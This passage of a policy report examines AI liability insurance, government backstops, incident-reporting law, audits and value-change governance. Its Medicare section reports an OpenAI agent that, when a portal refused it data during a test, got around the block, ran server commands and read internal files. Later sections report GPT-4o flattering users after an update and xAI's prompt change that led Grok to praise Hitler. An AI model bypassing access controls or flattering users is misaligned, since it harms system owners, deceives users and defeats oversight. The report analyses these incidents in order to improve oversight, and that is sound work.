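Parametrix, a company that models the cost of outages, estimated within a week that the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion, including $1.94 billion at health companies and $1.15 billion at banks. It expected insurers to pay 10 to 20% of the total, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion. Its chief executive put the worldwide loss at around $15 billion. These figures are rough because they come from models, not a count of claims.

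CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the rest. Their policies had large deductibles and low limits, and cyber policies typically pay for lost income only after a waiting period of several hours. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, said it had lost $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability at a few million dollars. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of its case go ahead. Delta's insurance would not have covered the time and holidays that passengers lost.

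Leung and colleagues write that if a big AI provider failed without disturbing the insurance market, this would suggest they had overestimated the problem of correlated losses. Insurers coped easily with the CrowdStrike outage, but largely because they had covered so little of the loss. A faulty model could also do damage for longer, because people notice a crashed computer within minutes, while a benefits tool that omits medical evidence might go unnoticed for months.

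### Silent cover and the new exclusions

If a widely used model failed, many of the claims would fall under policies that neither name nor exclude AI, an arrangement known as silent cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* describes a July 2026 report by the AI insurer AIUC, which found that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in silent cover and largely unpriced. AIUC has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells explicit AI cover, but the finding is plausible. One insurer may cover a hospital's negligence, a bank's cyber losses and a vendor's product liability without knowing that all three rely on the same model. That insurer would then hold far less capital than the last row of the table calls for.

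Insurers have responded by preparing exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional forms for general-liability policies. These policies cover ordinary claims by outsiders, such as injury, property damage and defamation. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the coverage each form removes. The last column applies the forms to two claims discussed earlier, assuming that the ambulance-dispatch system uses generative AI.

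| Form | What it removes | Claims that lose cover |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI | The ambulance patient's, and a defamation claim like Wolf River's |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The defamation claim |
| CG 35 08 | Generative-AI losses under cover for products and completed work | The patient's claim against the vendor that sold the system |

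The National Law Review warns that "arising out of" is broad, because the AI need not be the only cause of the injury. But the forms concern generative AI, so they shouldn't affect a conventional model that scores payments for fraud.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has a much wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions or decisions, and so clearly includes a fraud model. The exclusion also applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because a complaint mentions AI. Jones Day, which advises policyholders, points out that courts read exclusions narrowly, and Berkley might well lose a case in which AI had played no real part.

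*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, Great American and Fairfax among the other insurers that filed for exclusions, and reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. By mid-2026 there were 2,369 exclusions on file across 49 states, a count of filings rather than policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the rollout as limited, and AIG says it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. So far most insurers have obtained the option to exclude AI but have not used it much.

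They may use it at coming renewals. ISO is considering further exclusions for AI agents. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that AI exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to buy elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Marsh earns money by placing insurance, so it has a commercial reason to object, but it also has enough customers to influence insurers. Cyber policies have changed less. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), written in December, finds that they do not yet commonly exclude attacks by AI agents. A business attacked by an agent may therefore have cover even if the company that ran the agent does not.

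An exclusion changes only who pays for the loss. The operator pays first, and if it runs out of money, the injured person goes uncompensated. The insurer also loses its reason to ask whether the operator has a fallback. Allianz, another large insurer, now has a category for losses that AI did not start but that grew because a firm could not manage without AI. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) reports, however, that AI would not yet rank among Allianz's top 20 causes of commercial claims.

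### How much cover can a firm buy?

Munich Re sells cover for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. AIUC offers the same maximum, and Armilla offers up to $25 million. OpenAI had reportedly arranged about $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025. These sums would pay for a badly injured patient or a failed project, but AIUC's July report describes a severe event that would cause about $100 billion in direct losses, enough to exhaust 2,000 policies of $50 million each. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* stresses that this event is a scenario and not a forecast.

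Smaller firms are getting more choice of AI insurance. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, available from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Among other things, the policy covers agents that exceed their authority.

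Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market as of May 2026. They listed 55 threats, from invented answers to dependence on a few models, and 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 pairs from public material, recording whether the product named the threat as covered, was silent on it, excluded it or took no position, and settled disagreements by discussion. Language models helped to find sources but did not judge the pairs.

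Only 461 pairs showed any position. Of these, 243 were named cover, 127 were silent and 91 were exclusions. "Slightly more than half covered" is generous, because the coders accepted marketing pages as evidence of cover and counted just three threats as excluded under the ISO forms, which might exclude many more. Each pair also counts equally, whether it involves thousands of dollars or billions. CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, that shows much less cover, with ordinary policies excluding 90 of 112 combinations of AI risk and policy type. Part of the gap arises because Leung and colleagues included specialist AI products. But the table is hard to reconcile with CSIS's own statement that people generally take today's policies to cover AI.

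Two of Leung and colleagues' findings don't depend on these totals. First, they found no product that covers the combined losses of many customers when a shared model fails. Second, in a companion study of 3,054 reported incidents, the cover on offer had little to do with what had gone wrong. Seven products listed model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although the incidents included no case of it. Only three listed deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift rarely makes the news, so some cases are probably missing, but insurers still seem to sell cover for what they can measure.

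### Who would pay under each remedy

The proposals for correlated AI losses are mostly based on older schemes. Several include a backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers can bear.

| Arrangement | Pays first | Pays next | Bears the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cover | The insurer, up to the required limit | The firm at fault, until its money runs out | Victims |
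| Mutual pool | The pool's savings | Members, through extra payments | The firm at fault, then victims |
| US nuclear liability | Private insurers, $500m per site | All reactor owners, up to about $166m per reactor | Victims, unless Congress acts |
| US terrorism reinsurance | Each insurer, up to 20% of its yearly premiums | Government 80%, insurer 20% | Above $100bn a year, policyholders and victims, unless Congress acts |
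| AIUC's sketch for AI | Private cover, about $500m | An industry pool in the low tens of billions | The federal government |

LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain AI applications, together with strict liability for some harms. Compulsory insurance would help where a firm could not otherwise pay the damages it owed. But legally requiring insurers to sell this cover would be harder than requiring firms to buy it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover that nobody offers.

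Compulsory cover could tempt insurers to be careless, in addition to creating the usual moral hazard. An insurer with $1 billion could promise $10 billion to users of one model, collect premiums in 99 years out of 100 and go bankrupt in the other. It would be judgment-proof, like the firms it was supposed to discipline. Solvency regulators exist to prevent this, but to do so they would need to know which customers share a model.

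A mutual insurance pool of 1,000 hospitals that run the same model offers little protection when the model fails. If each hospital loses $10 million and the pool then collects $10 million from each to cover the claims, every hospital bears its own loss. Saving that amount in advance would take a century if each hospital contributed $100,000 a year. A pool works better if its members use different models, or if they are the developers, since one developer can fail while the others stay solvent. Members might then take less care because the others share their losses, though each also has a reason to monitor the others.

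Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurance pays the first $500 million after a reactor accident. Every reactor owner in the country then contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion. The Act caps the owners' liability at that total and commits Congress only to deciding what to do about any further losses, although CSIS describes the government as standing behind both layers.

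After a $10 billion accident, the owner of the failed reactor would pay about $100 million into the shared layer, the same as the owner of every other reactor. The owner would still have reason to be careful, because it would also lose a plant worth billions. The other owners would not want to pay for its mistakes, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. A developer whose model fails might lose much less than a reactor owner, because it can release a corrected version within days. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Five developers sharing a $20 billion pool would owe $4 billion each, and they might reasonably refuse to share the losses of a rival they thought reckless.

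CSIS also points out that reactors are in known locations and regulated by one agency, whereas a model runs inside thousands of businesses with no common regulator. The statute would have to define in advance what counts as a model failure, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. Merck's insurers spent years disputing a $1.4 billion claim over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, until they settled in January 2024.

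**Terrorism reinsurance.** After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act the following year. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the government shares the losses once the Treasury has certified an attack and the industry's losses pass $200 million. An insurer that collects $1 billion a year in the relevant premiums and has $600 million in claims would pay the first $200 million, which is a fifth of its premiums, and a fifth of the remaining $400 million, for a total of $280 million. The government would pay the other $320 million, and might later recover money through a surcharge on business policies.

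The government charges nothing in advance for its guarantee. AIUC warns in its report that this works as a subsidy, and cites evidence of moral hazard. That hazard would be greater with AI, because a developer has far more influence over whether its model fails than an office tower's owner has over whether terrorists attack. Insurers would also have less reason to find out how many of their customers use the same model. Britain's terrorism pool, Pool Re, does pay the Treasury for its guarantee.

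### The four CSIS proposals

CSIS wants the federal government to begin by creating a database of AI incidents that would give insurers the loss data they lack. Taxpayers would fund it, and firms that reported voluntarily would get confidentiality and some protection from enforcement. If that protection is too broad, a firm could report a fault and keep running the system. The data should help insurers price coverage for common errors, but it would be of little use for estimating the chance that a shared model fails everywhere.

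State insurance regulators would also agree on how broad exclusions may be, identify gaps in coverage, and make each insurer declare whether its policies cover AI, exclude it or do not address it. Lloyd's of London required something similar for cyber risk from 2019. This would cost little and is probably the best of the four. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, but a hospital that knows it has no cover can look for it elsewhere or prepare a fallback.

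The third proposal is a staged backstop like the one AIUC sketched, in which public money pays only after the industry's own money runs out. Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a market will develop without help. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing". But even a backstop that never pays out can make developers and insurers less careful.

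Finally, governments would license independent organisations to verify AI systems, so that insurers could tell safer customers from riskier ones. Connecticut plans to license up to five such organisations from July 2027. The developer would normally pay for its own verification. Gabriel Weil, a critic, compares this to the way customers shopped among credit-rating agencies for good ratings before the 2008 crisis. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public licence and could not own shares in the companies they check. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, sponsored the CSIS paper.

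The legal reward for verification is more worrying. An Ohio bill that CSIS treats as the model text would presume that a verified company is not liable for the kinds of harm its verifier had assessed. A claimant could rebut that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, deceit or concealment. A dispatch vendor that was merely careless after passing its check would owe the patient nothing, and its insurer would have no reason to inspect it.

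### Does a backstop subsidise risk?

Suppose a shared model has a 1% chance each year of causing $60 billion in harm, and its developer and insurers can pay $20 billion. A government promise to pay the other $40 billion is worth $400 million a year. If the developer gets it free, other people are paying for part of its product. Suppose also that $250 million a year of extra testing would halve the risk. This would reduce the average yearly harm by $300 million, but the developer and its insurers would save only $100 million of that, so they have no financial reason to do the testing.

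The usual reply is that governments already bear such losses without charging for them. In September 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which reportedly had no cyber insurance. The British government promised to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan, partly to protect the company's suppliers, although nobody had paid a premium for that protection.

The reply is partly right in the example. Even without a backstop, a developer that can pay only $20 billion saves just $100 million by testing, so promising a backstop doesn't make it less careful. The promise moves the remaining loss from victims to taxpayers. But companies such as Google and Microsoft could pay far more than $20 billion. For them, a backstop that starts where private insurance stops would be a subsidy and would remove a reason to be careful. The backstop should start only above what the developer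 itself can pay.

The government could also charge the developer a fee. A flat fee of $400 million would repay taxpayers on average but wouldn't affect the developer's decision about testing, because it would owe the fee either way. If the fee fell by half when the risk did, testing would save the developer $300 million in total, more than the testing costs. To set such a fee, the government would have to judge which developers are safer, which insurers can't yet do reliably.

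It could begin with things that are easier to check, such as how many essential services run on the same version of a model and how many of those have a tested fallback. In this section's opening example, splitting the firms among four models cuts the largest likely loss from $10 billion to $2.5 billion. If they all kept one model but fallbacks limited each firm's loss to $2 million, the largest loss would be $2 billion. Either measure must be in place before a failure to reduce the loss, so it is too late to require them during an emergency rescue.

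## What can the public and regulators see?

A government can't charge a developer according to how many essential services run on its model until it knows the number. Companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, as Chatham House, a London think tank, points out. Outsiders can get some of it through public registers, incident reports, independent audits, regulators' inspections and researchers' own tests.

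| Channel | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | That a system exists, who runs it and why | Whether it works |
| Incident reports | A sudden failure with an identifiable victim | Harm that nobody connects to the system |
| Independent audit | Faults that the auditor's test measures | Other faults, and any that a later update causes |
| Regulator's inspection | What a company knows but has not published | What the company never recorded |
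| Outside research | Patterns in how a system treats many people | Its inner workings, unless the company gives access |

Every subpostmaster knew that Horizon existed, so they would have learned nothing from a register that listed it. An inspector with access to Fujitsu's records of errors in Horizon might have ended the prosecutions years earlier.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved outside researchers demand data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but the AI Act gives them no such right over a benefits tool or a bank's fraud model. Chatham House suggests that outsiders monitor AI systems through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch trading before they inspect a firm, but concedes that this gives only partial visibility. It gives almost none where a system has no public interface. Researchers cannot lawfully test a benefits system with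 invented claims the way they can test a chatbot with questions.

### Why a slow shift escapes incident reports

Suppose a benefits agency decides 1 million claims a year and wrongly refuses 4% of them. A software update raises the rate to 4.6%, so 6,000 more families a year lose money they are owed. A local office that decides 500 claims a year now wrongly refuses about 23 instead of 20, but that number often varies by four in either direction by chance. No family can tell whether the update or an ordinary mistake caused its refusal. Nobody therefore has all of what an incident report needs, which is an event, a victim and a probable cause.

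The agency could find the change by checking random samples of decisions from before and after the update. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need to check about 18,000 decisions from each period. At 20 minutes each, that is 12,000 hours of work, or about seven staff for a year.

A method that takes less work is to leave a random 5% of claims on the old version. If the old version refuses 20% of claims and the new one 20.6%, the gap after a year is more than three times the standard error, and nobody has had to recheck any cases. The comparison shows that the new version refuses more people, not that the extra refusals are wrong, but that is enough reason to start checking. The method also keeps the old version running as a fallback. It fails if the old version has the same fault, or if the agency replaces the old version after every small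 update, because the standard of comparison then drifts too.

Users cannot complain about some shifts in an AI system's behaviour because no individual user can see them. If a search engine's summaries gradually come to favour one kind of source, each reader still sees an acceptable answer, and only someone who compares millions of answers over time will notice the change.

### What EU law requires, and from when

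Article 72 of the AI Act suits slow shifts better than most rules do because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, under a written plan. The Act does not require the provider to publish what it finds. The Commission was due to impose a standard form for the plan, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, replaces that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can then fit the plan to their own organisation, but regulators will find it harder to compare data across providers.

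The EU AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a provider to report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The deadlines are shorter for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the authority must take measures within seven days of a report, and an operator that gets no answer from the provider within 24 hours takes over the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* lists early detection of risks as one aim of the reports. But the 15-day period never starts if the provider doesn't sample its decisions and so never becomes aware of 6,000 extra refusals.

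These duties have little practical effect yet. The amendment postpones the parts of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set most of their requirements. It does not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which began to apply in August 2026, but those articles probably have no high-risk systems to cover until the classification rules apply.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers |
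| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for standalone systems, such as benefits and dispatch tools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. A private ambulance company could install dispatch software in November 2027 and owe no incident reports as long as the design stayed the same. The vendor could also keep selling new copies of it. The exemption spares companies the cost of recertifying old products, but it covers the systems people have had the longest to come to depend on. It also gives vendors a reason to describe every update as minor.

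The Act's public database has a related weakness. Providers must register high-risk systems, and public authorities must register their use of them, but private operators need not. A provider that decides a system on the Act's high-risk list poses no significant risk, and so is exempt from the main duties, must still register it. However, the European Union has deleted the entry in which the provider would have summarised its reasons. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but a claimants' group reading the database will learn only which permitted ground the provider relied on, not why it thinks that ground applies.

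Regulators' inspection powers have grown, at least on paper. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, now supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI within the largest platforms and search engines. It can enter premises, copy records, question staff, order a company to keep its data and give access to a system, and bring in outside experts. A company that refuses may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Google's AI Overviews would fall under the AI Office. If a small vendor built a dispatch product on another company's model, a national authority would supervise the product and the Commission would supervise the model, so no single inspector would see the whole system.

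The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through experts, fine the developers and order a model withdrawn. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadlines come from a code of practice that developers can choose to sign, as OpenAI has.

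### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much of California's wording but sets a general deadline of 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

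California will receive reports only of events that meet its law's definition of an incident. The definition covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or tampered model or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The harm to the 6,000 families falls outside this definition. Almost any failure of a conventional fraud or benefits model does too, because the law applies only to developers of frontier models. This scope is defensible for a law about catastrophes, but it leaves ordinary failures of coordination infrastructure to the press and the courts. The public will not see the incident reports either, because California exempts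 them from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary.

### How many comply?

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that 70 government bodies were using or trying out 433 AI systems. Only about 5% of the systems were in the national algorithm register. Registration was voluntary and many of the systems were experiments, which explains part of the gap. Britain had made its register compulsory for central departments in February 2024, yet the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, counted only 33 entries in January 2025. Both registers have grown since, but it is hard to judge how complete a register is from the number of entries unless someone has separately counted the systems in use, as the Dutch auditors did.

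New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, and the 2026 edition was the longest so far. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) notes that the list depends on agencies reporting their own tools. An agency that does not recognise a feature of its software as AI will leave it out.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required private employers that rely on software to screen job applicants to have it independently tested each year for racial and gender bias, publish the result and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for these documents as if they were applying for jobs. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices (about 3%).

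Nobody can say how many of the employers without a published audit broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets one of these conditions, and two companies that rent the same product can have different duties. An employer with no published audit may not use such software, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may have done an audit and kept it private. The paper calls this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether the employer complied.

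Nearly all the audits that employers published reported ratios above 0.8. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below that as a warning sign. Auditors calculate it by dividing the rate at which the software selects one group by the rate for the most-selected group. If the software advances 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio for women is 0.76. The software may really be fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason not to publish them, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fine, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one violation.

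The study took place within months of the law taking effect, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor. The state comptroller's later review of the law's enforcement covered two full years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer department found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Enforcement also depended on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has promised to fix its complaint handling and, where appropriate, to ask for demonstrations of the software.

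Vendors usually hold the training data and the model, but the law puts its duties on employers, who often cannot inspect either. Such a law would work better if every employer had to declare which screening software it uses, whether or not it thinks the software is covered. Inspectors could then choose employers to check without waiting for applicants to complain about software they may not know exists.

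### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it a question about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal refused the agent some of the information it requested, and the agent got around the block. It ran commands on the server without a password, read internal program files and saved a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

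Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The government tabled them in parliament in November after a senator asked for them.

| Interval | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's record of it, by 12 August | 54 days | Live monitoring by OpenAI, or checks of the portal's logs |
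| That record to OpenAI's email of 10 September | 29 days | A duty to warn the owner of the system |
| Email to the portal going offline on 15 September | 5 days | A staffed contact point for urgent reports |
| Email to the AI Safety Institute and prime minister's office hearing of it on 19 September | 9 days | A duty to inform a central body at once |

A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first eight weeks, because these generally start when a company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI found the break-in only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs after other incidents. If it had been required to monitor agents while they worked, it might have caught the break-in in June, but the EU's monitoring duty covers high-risk systems on the market, not agents in a developer's internal tests. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could also have spotted the intrusion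 in its own logs.

OpenAI attributed the next four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If this cybersecurity breach counted as serious, the European code's five-day limit would have required a report by 17 August, but to the AI Office in Brussels, which has no duty to warn the Australian government. The incident involved no death, injury or catastrophe, so it seems to fall outside California's definition, and New York's law had not taken effect. A suitable rule would require a developer to warn the owner of any system its agent has entered without permission, within perhaps 72 hours of having good reason to suspect it. The developer could send a short warning and finish its investigation afterwards.

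OpenAI sent its email to an address where Services Australia collects security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent found the way in. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident only after someone in the minister's office texted the agency to ask whether it had been told. European rules would have helped with this last delay, because they require a national authority that learns of a serious incident to notify the Commission immediately. They would not have made Services Australia disconnect the portal sooner, since it acted within seven days of the email.

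The known damage was small, and the agency rated the incident "low" in impact. But for 88 days, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

### Secrecy and confidential reports

Officials and companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. In September OpenAI said it would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed minor investigation. If it had counted twelve business days from 12 August, it would have disclosed the Medicare weakness on 28 August, while the portal was still online and unrepaired. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. That was sensible while staff were still checking for further damage, but an agreement without an end date would let either side keep an embarrassing incident secret indefinitely. It would be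 better to warn the owner at once and publish on a fixed date after the repair. Fraud models need some lasting secrecy, because criminals could stay just below a published threshold, but a bank can publish how many accounts it wrongly freezes without revealing how the model chooses them.

Fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has promised employers protection for publishing the audits that New York requires, so an honest employer may be giving evidence to people who will sue it. After a company is hacked, the same fear leads lawyers to keep investigators' findings out of writing. Full immunity would solve this problem, but it would also prevent victims from suing.

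Aviation has a narrower solution. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early because its crew misunderstood their clearance. It hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same error and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system passed the warning to other airlines. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report such mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

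An engineer at a dispatch vendor could use a similar scheme to report that an update made the software mix up two streets in testing, and other vendors could then check their own software. The scheme would suit frontier developers less well. Aviation has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters, but so few companies build frontier models that a detailed report might identify the company even with its name removed. Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many people kept silent. A confidential report to a neutral body would not have told Services Australia that its portal was open. Actual harm and break-ins therefore need compulsory reports that reach the people affected, and confidential reporting is better kept for near misses.

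### Who pays the auditor?

New York's employers choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors may therefore lose business by reporting serious bias and gain it by being lenient. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Under the usual system, each factory hired the firm that measured its pollution, and the firms reported many readings just below the legal limit. In the trial, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

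The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the central fund alone. Pollution is easier to re-measure than a model's fairness, since two competent AI auditors can disagree about which test to use. The design would still work reasonably well for systems such as hiring software or benefits tools. A regulator could collect a fee from each company, pick the auditor and have a second auditor repeat a tenth of the tests.

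California's legislature has considered less ambitious approaches. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. This would help expose bad auditors, but companies would still choose their own auditors. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would let state-approved private bodies certify developers, giving those developers a defence against some injury claims. It has the same drawbacks as the Ohio bill that would shield verified companies from liability.

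In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a developer can see unreleased models and internal tests, which an outsider with an ordinary account cannot. With access to the records of agents' runs, these evaluators might have found the Medicare break-in before August, though they would have had to search billions of runs. They could more plausibly have shortened the four-week delay after OpenAI learned of it, if they had been free to warn the Australian government themselves.

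The value of the pledges therefore depends on their terms. A company that invites evaluators can limit which records they see, stop them from publishing, or end the arrangement when they become inconvenient. Evaluators who work with the same colleagues for years may also become less impartial. American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and they rotate them partly for this reason. Those examiners also have legal powers that invited evaluators lack. A law could give evaluators a right to the records, a duty to report serious incidents to a regulator, and protection from removal without stated reasons. Even then, they would see only what happens at the developer. Someone would still have to examine a benefits agency's decisions to find out whether an update had led it to refuse 6,000 more families.

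## Who may change what the system pursues, and by what procedure?

Suppose an auditor finds that an update has led a benefits agency to refuse 6,000 more families. Someone at the vendor or the agency chose to release that update, and the families had no say in it. Rules on such changes, called value-change governance, have to address two problems. A developer may change a system's priorities without the consent of the people who rely on it, or a system may keep its old priorities long after the public's values have changed. Rules that make change harder help with the first problem but tend to worsen the second.

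### Three changes at OpenAI and xAI

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter its users. OpenAI said a week later that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, without an announcement, because it expected the change to be subtle. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

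Nobody at OpenAI seems to have decided that ChatGPT should flatter people. The model began to favor flattery as a side effect of being trained to earn good ratings, so a rule covering only deliberate policy changes would have missed the shift. Users' ratings are also a poor substitute for consent, because people who click on a pleasing answer have not agreed to a model that tries to please them.

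The second change was OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users objected, some because their work relied on the old model and others because they were attached to its manner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman said that suddenly withdrawing models "that users depended on in their workflows" had been a mistake, and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In January 2026 the company gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The protest worked for a while because the users were numerous and some of them paid for subscriptions they could cancel, an option families don't have with food assistance.

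xAI's change to its chatbot Grok required no training at all. Late on 7 July 2025 the company altered the software that feeds instructions to Grok's account on the social network X. Over the next 16 hours Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In its apology xAI said that the underlying model was not at fault. It blamed a few lines of text, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and another that told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Two months earlier, after an unauthorised edit had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI had promised that employees would no longer be able to change its instructions without review.

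Businesses that build on these models have somewhat more protection than people who use the chatbots. They can often keep their product on a specific version of a model, which stays the same until the developer retires it. Some public buyers are also entitled by contract to notice of changes. People affected by how these businesses and public buyers use the models usually have neither protection.

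### Update opacity

Even a well-meant improvement to a system can cause trouble if users don't know about it. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines what happens when expert users cannot say why an updated model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Its example is a hospital system that reads brain scans and recommends whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer her to a specialist centre, or monitor her. After eight months, the doctors have learned when to trust it. Then the hospitals upgrade their scanners, and the developer retrains the model on recent images. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations in borderline cases flip more often.

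Four days later, a junior doctor who has not heard about the update keeps a patient under observation when the patient needs a transfer, and the patient's condition worsens. The developer can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

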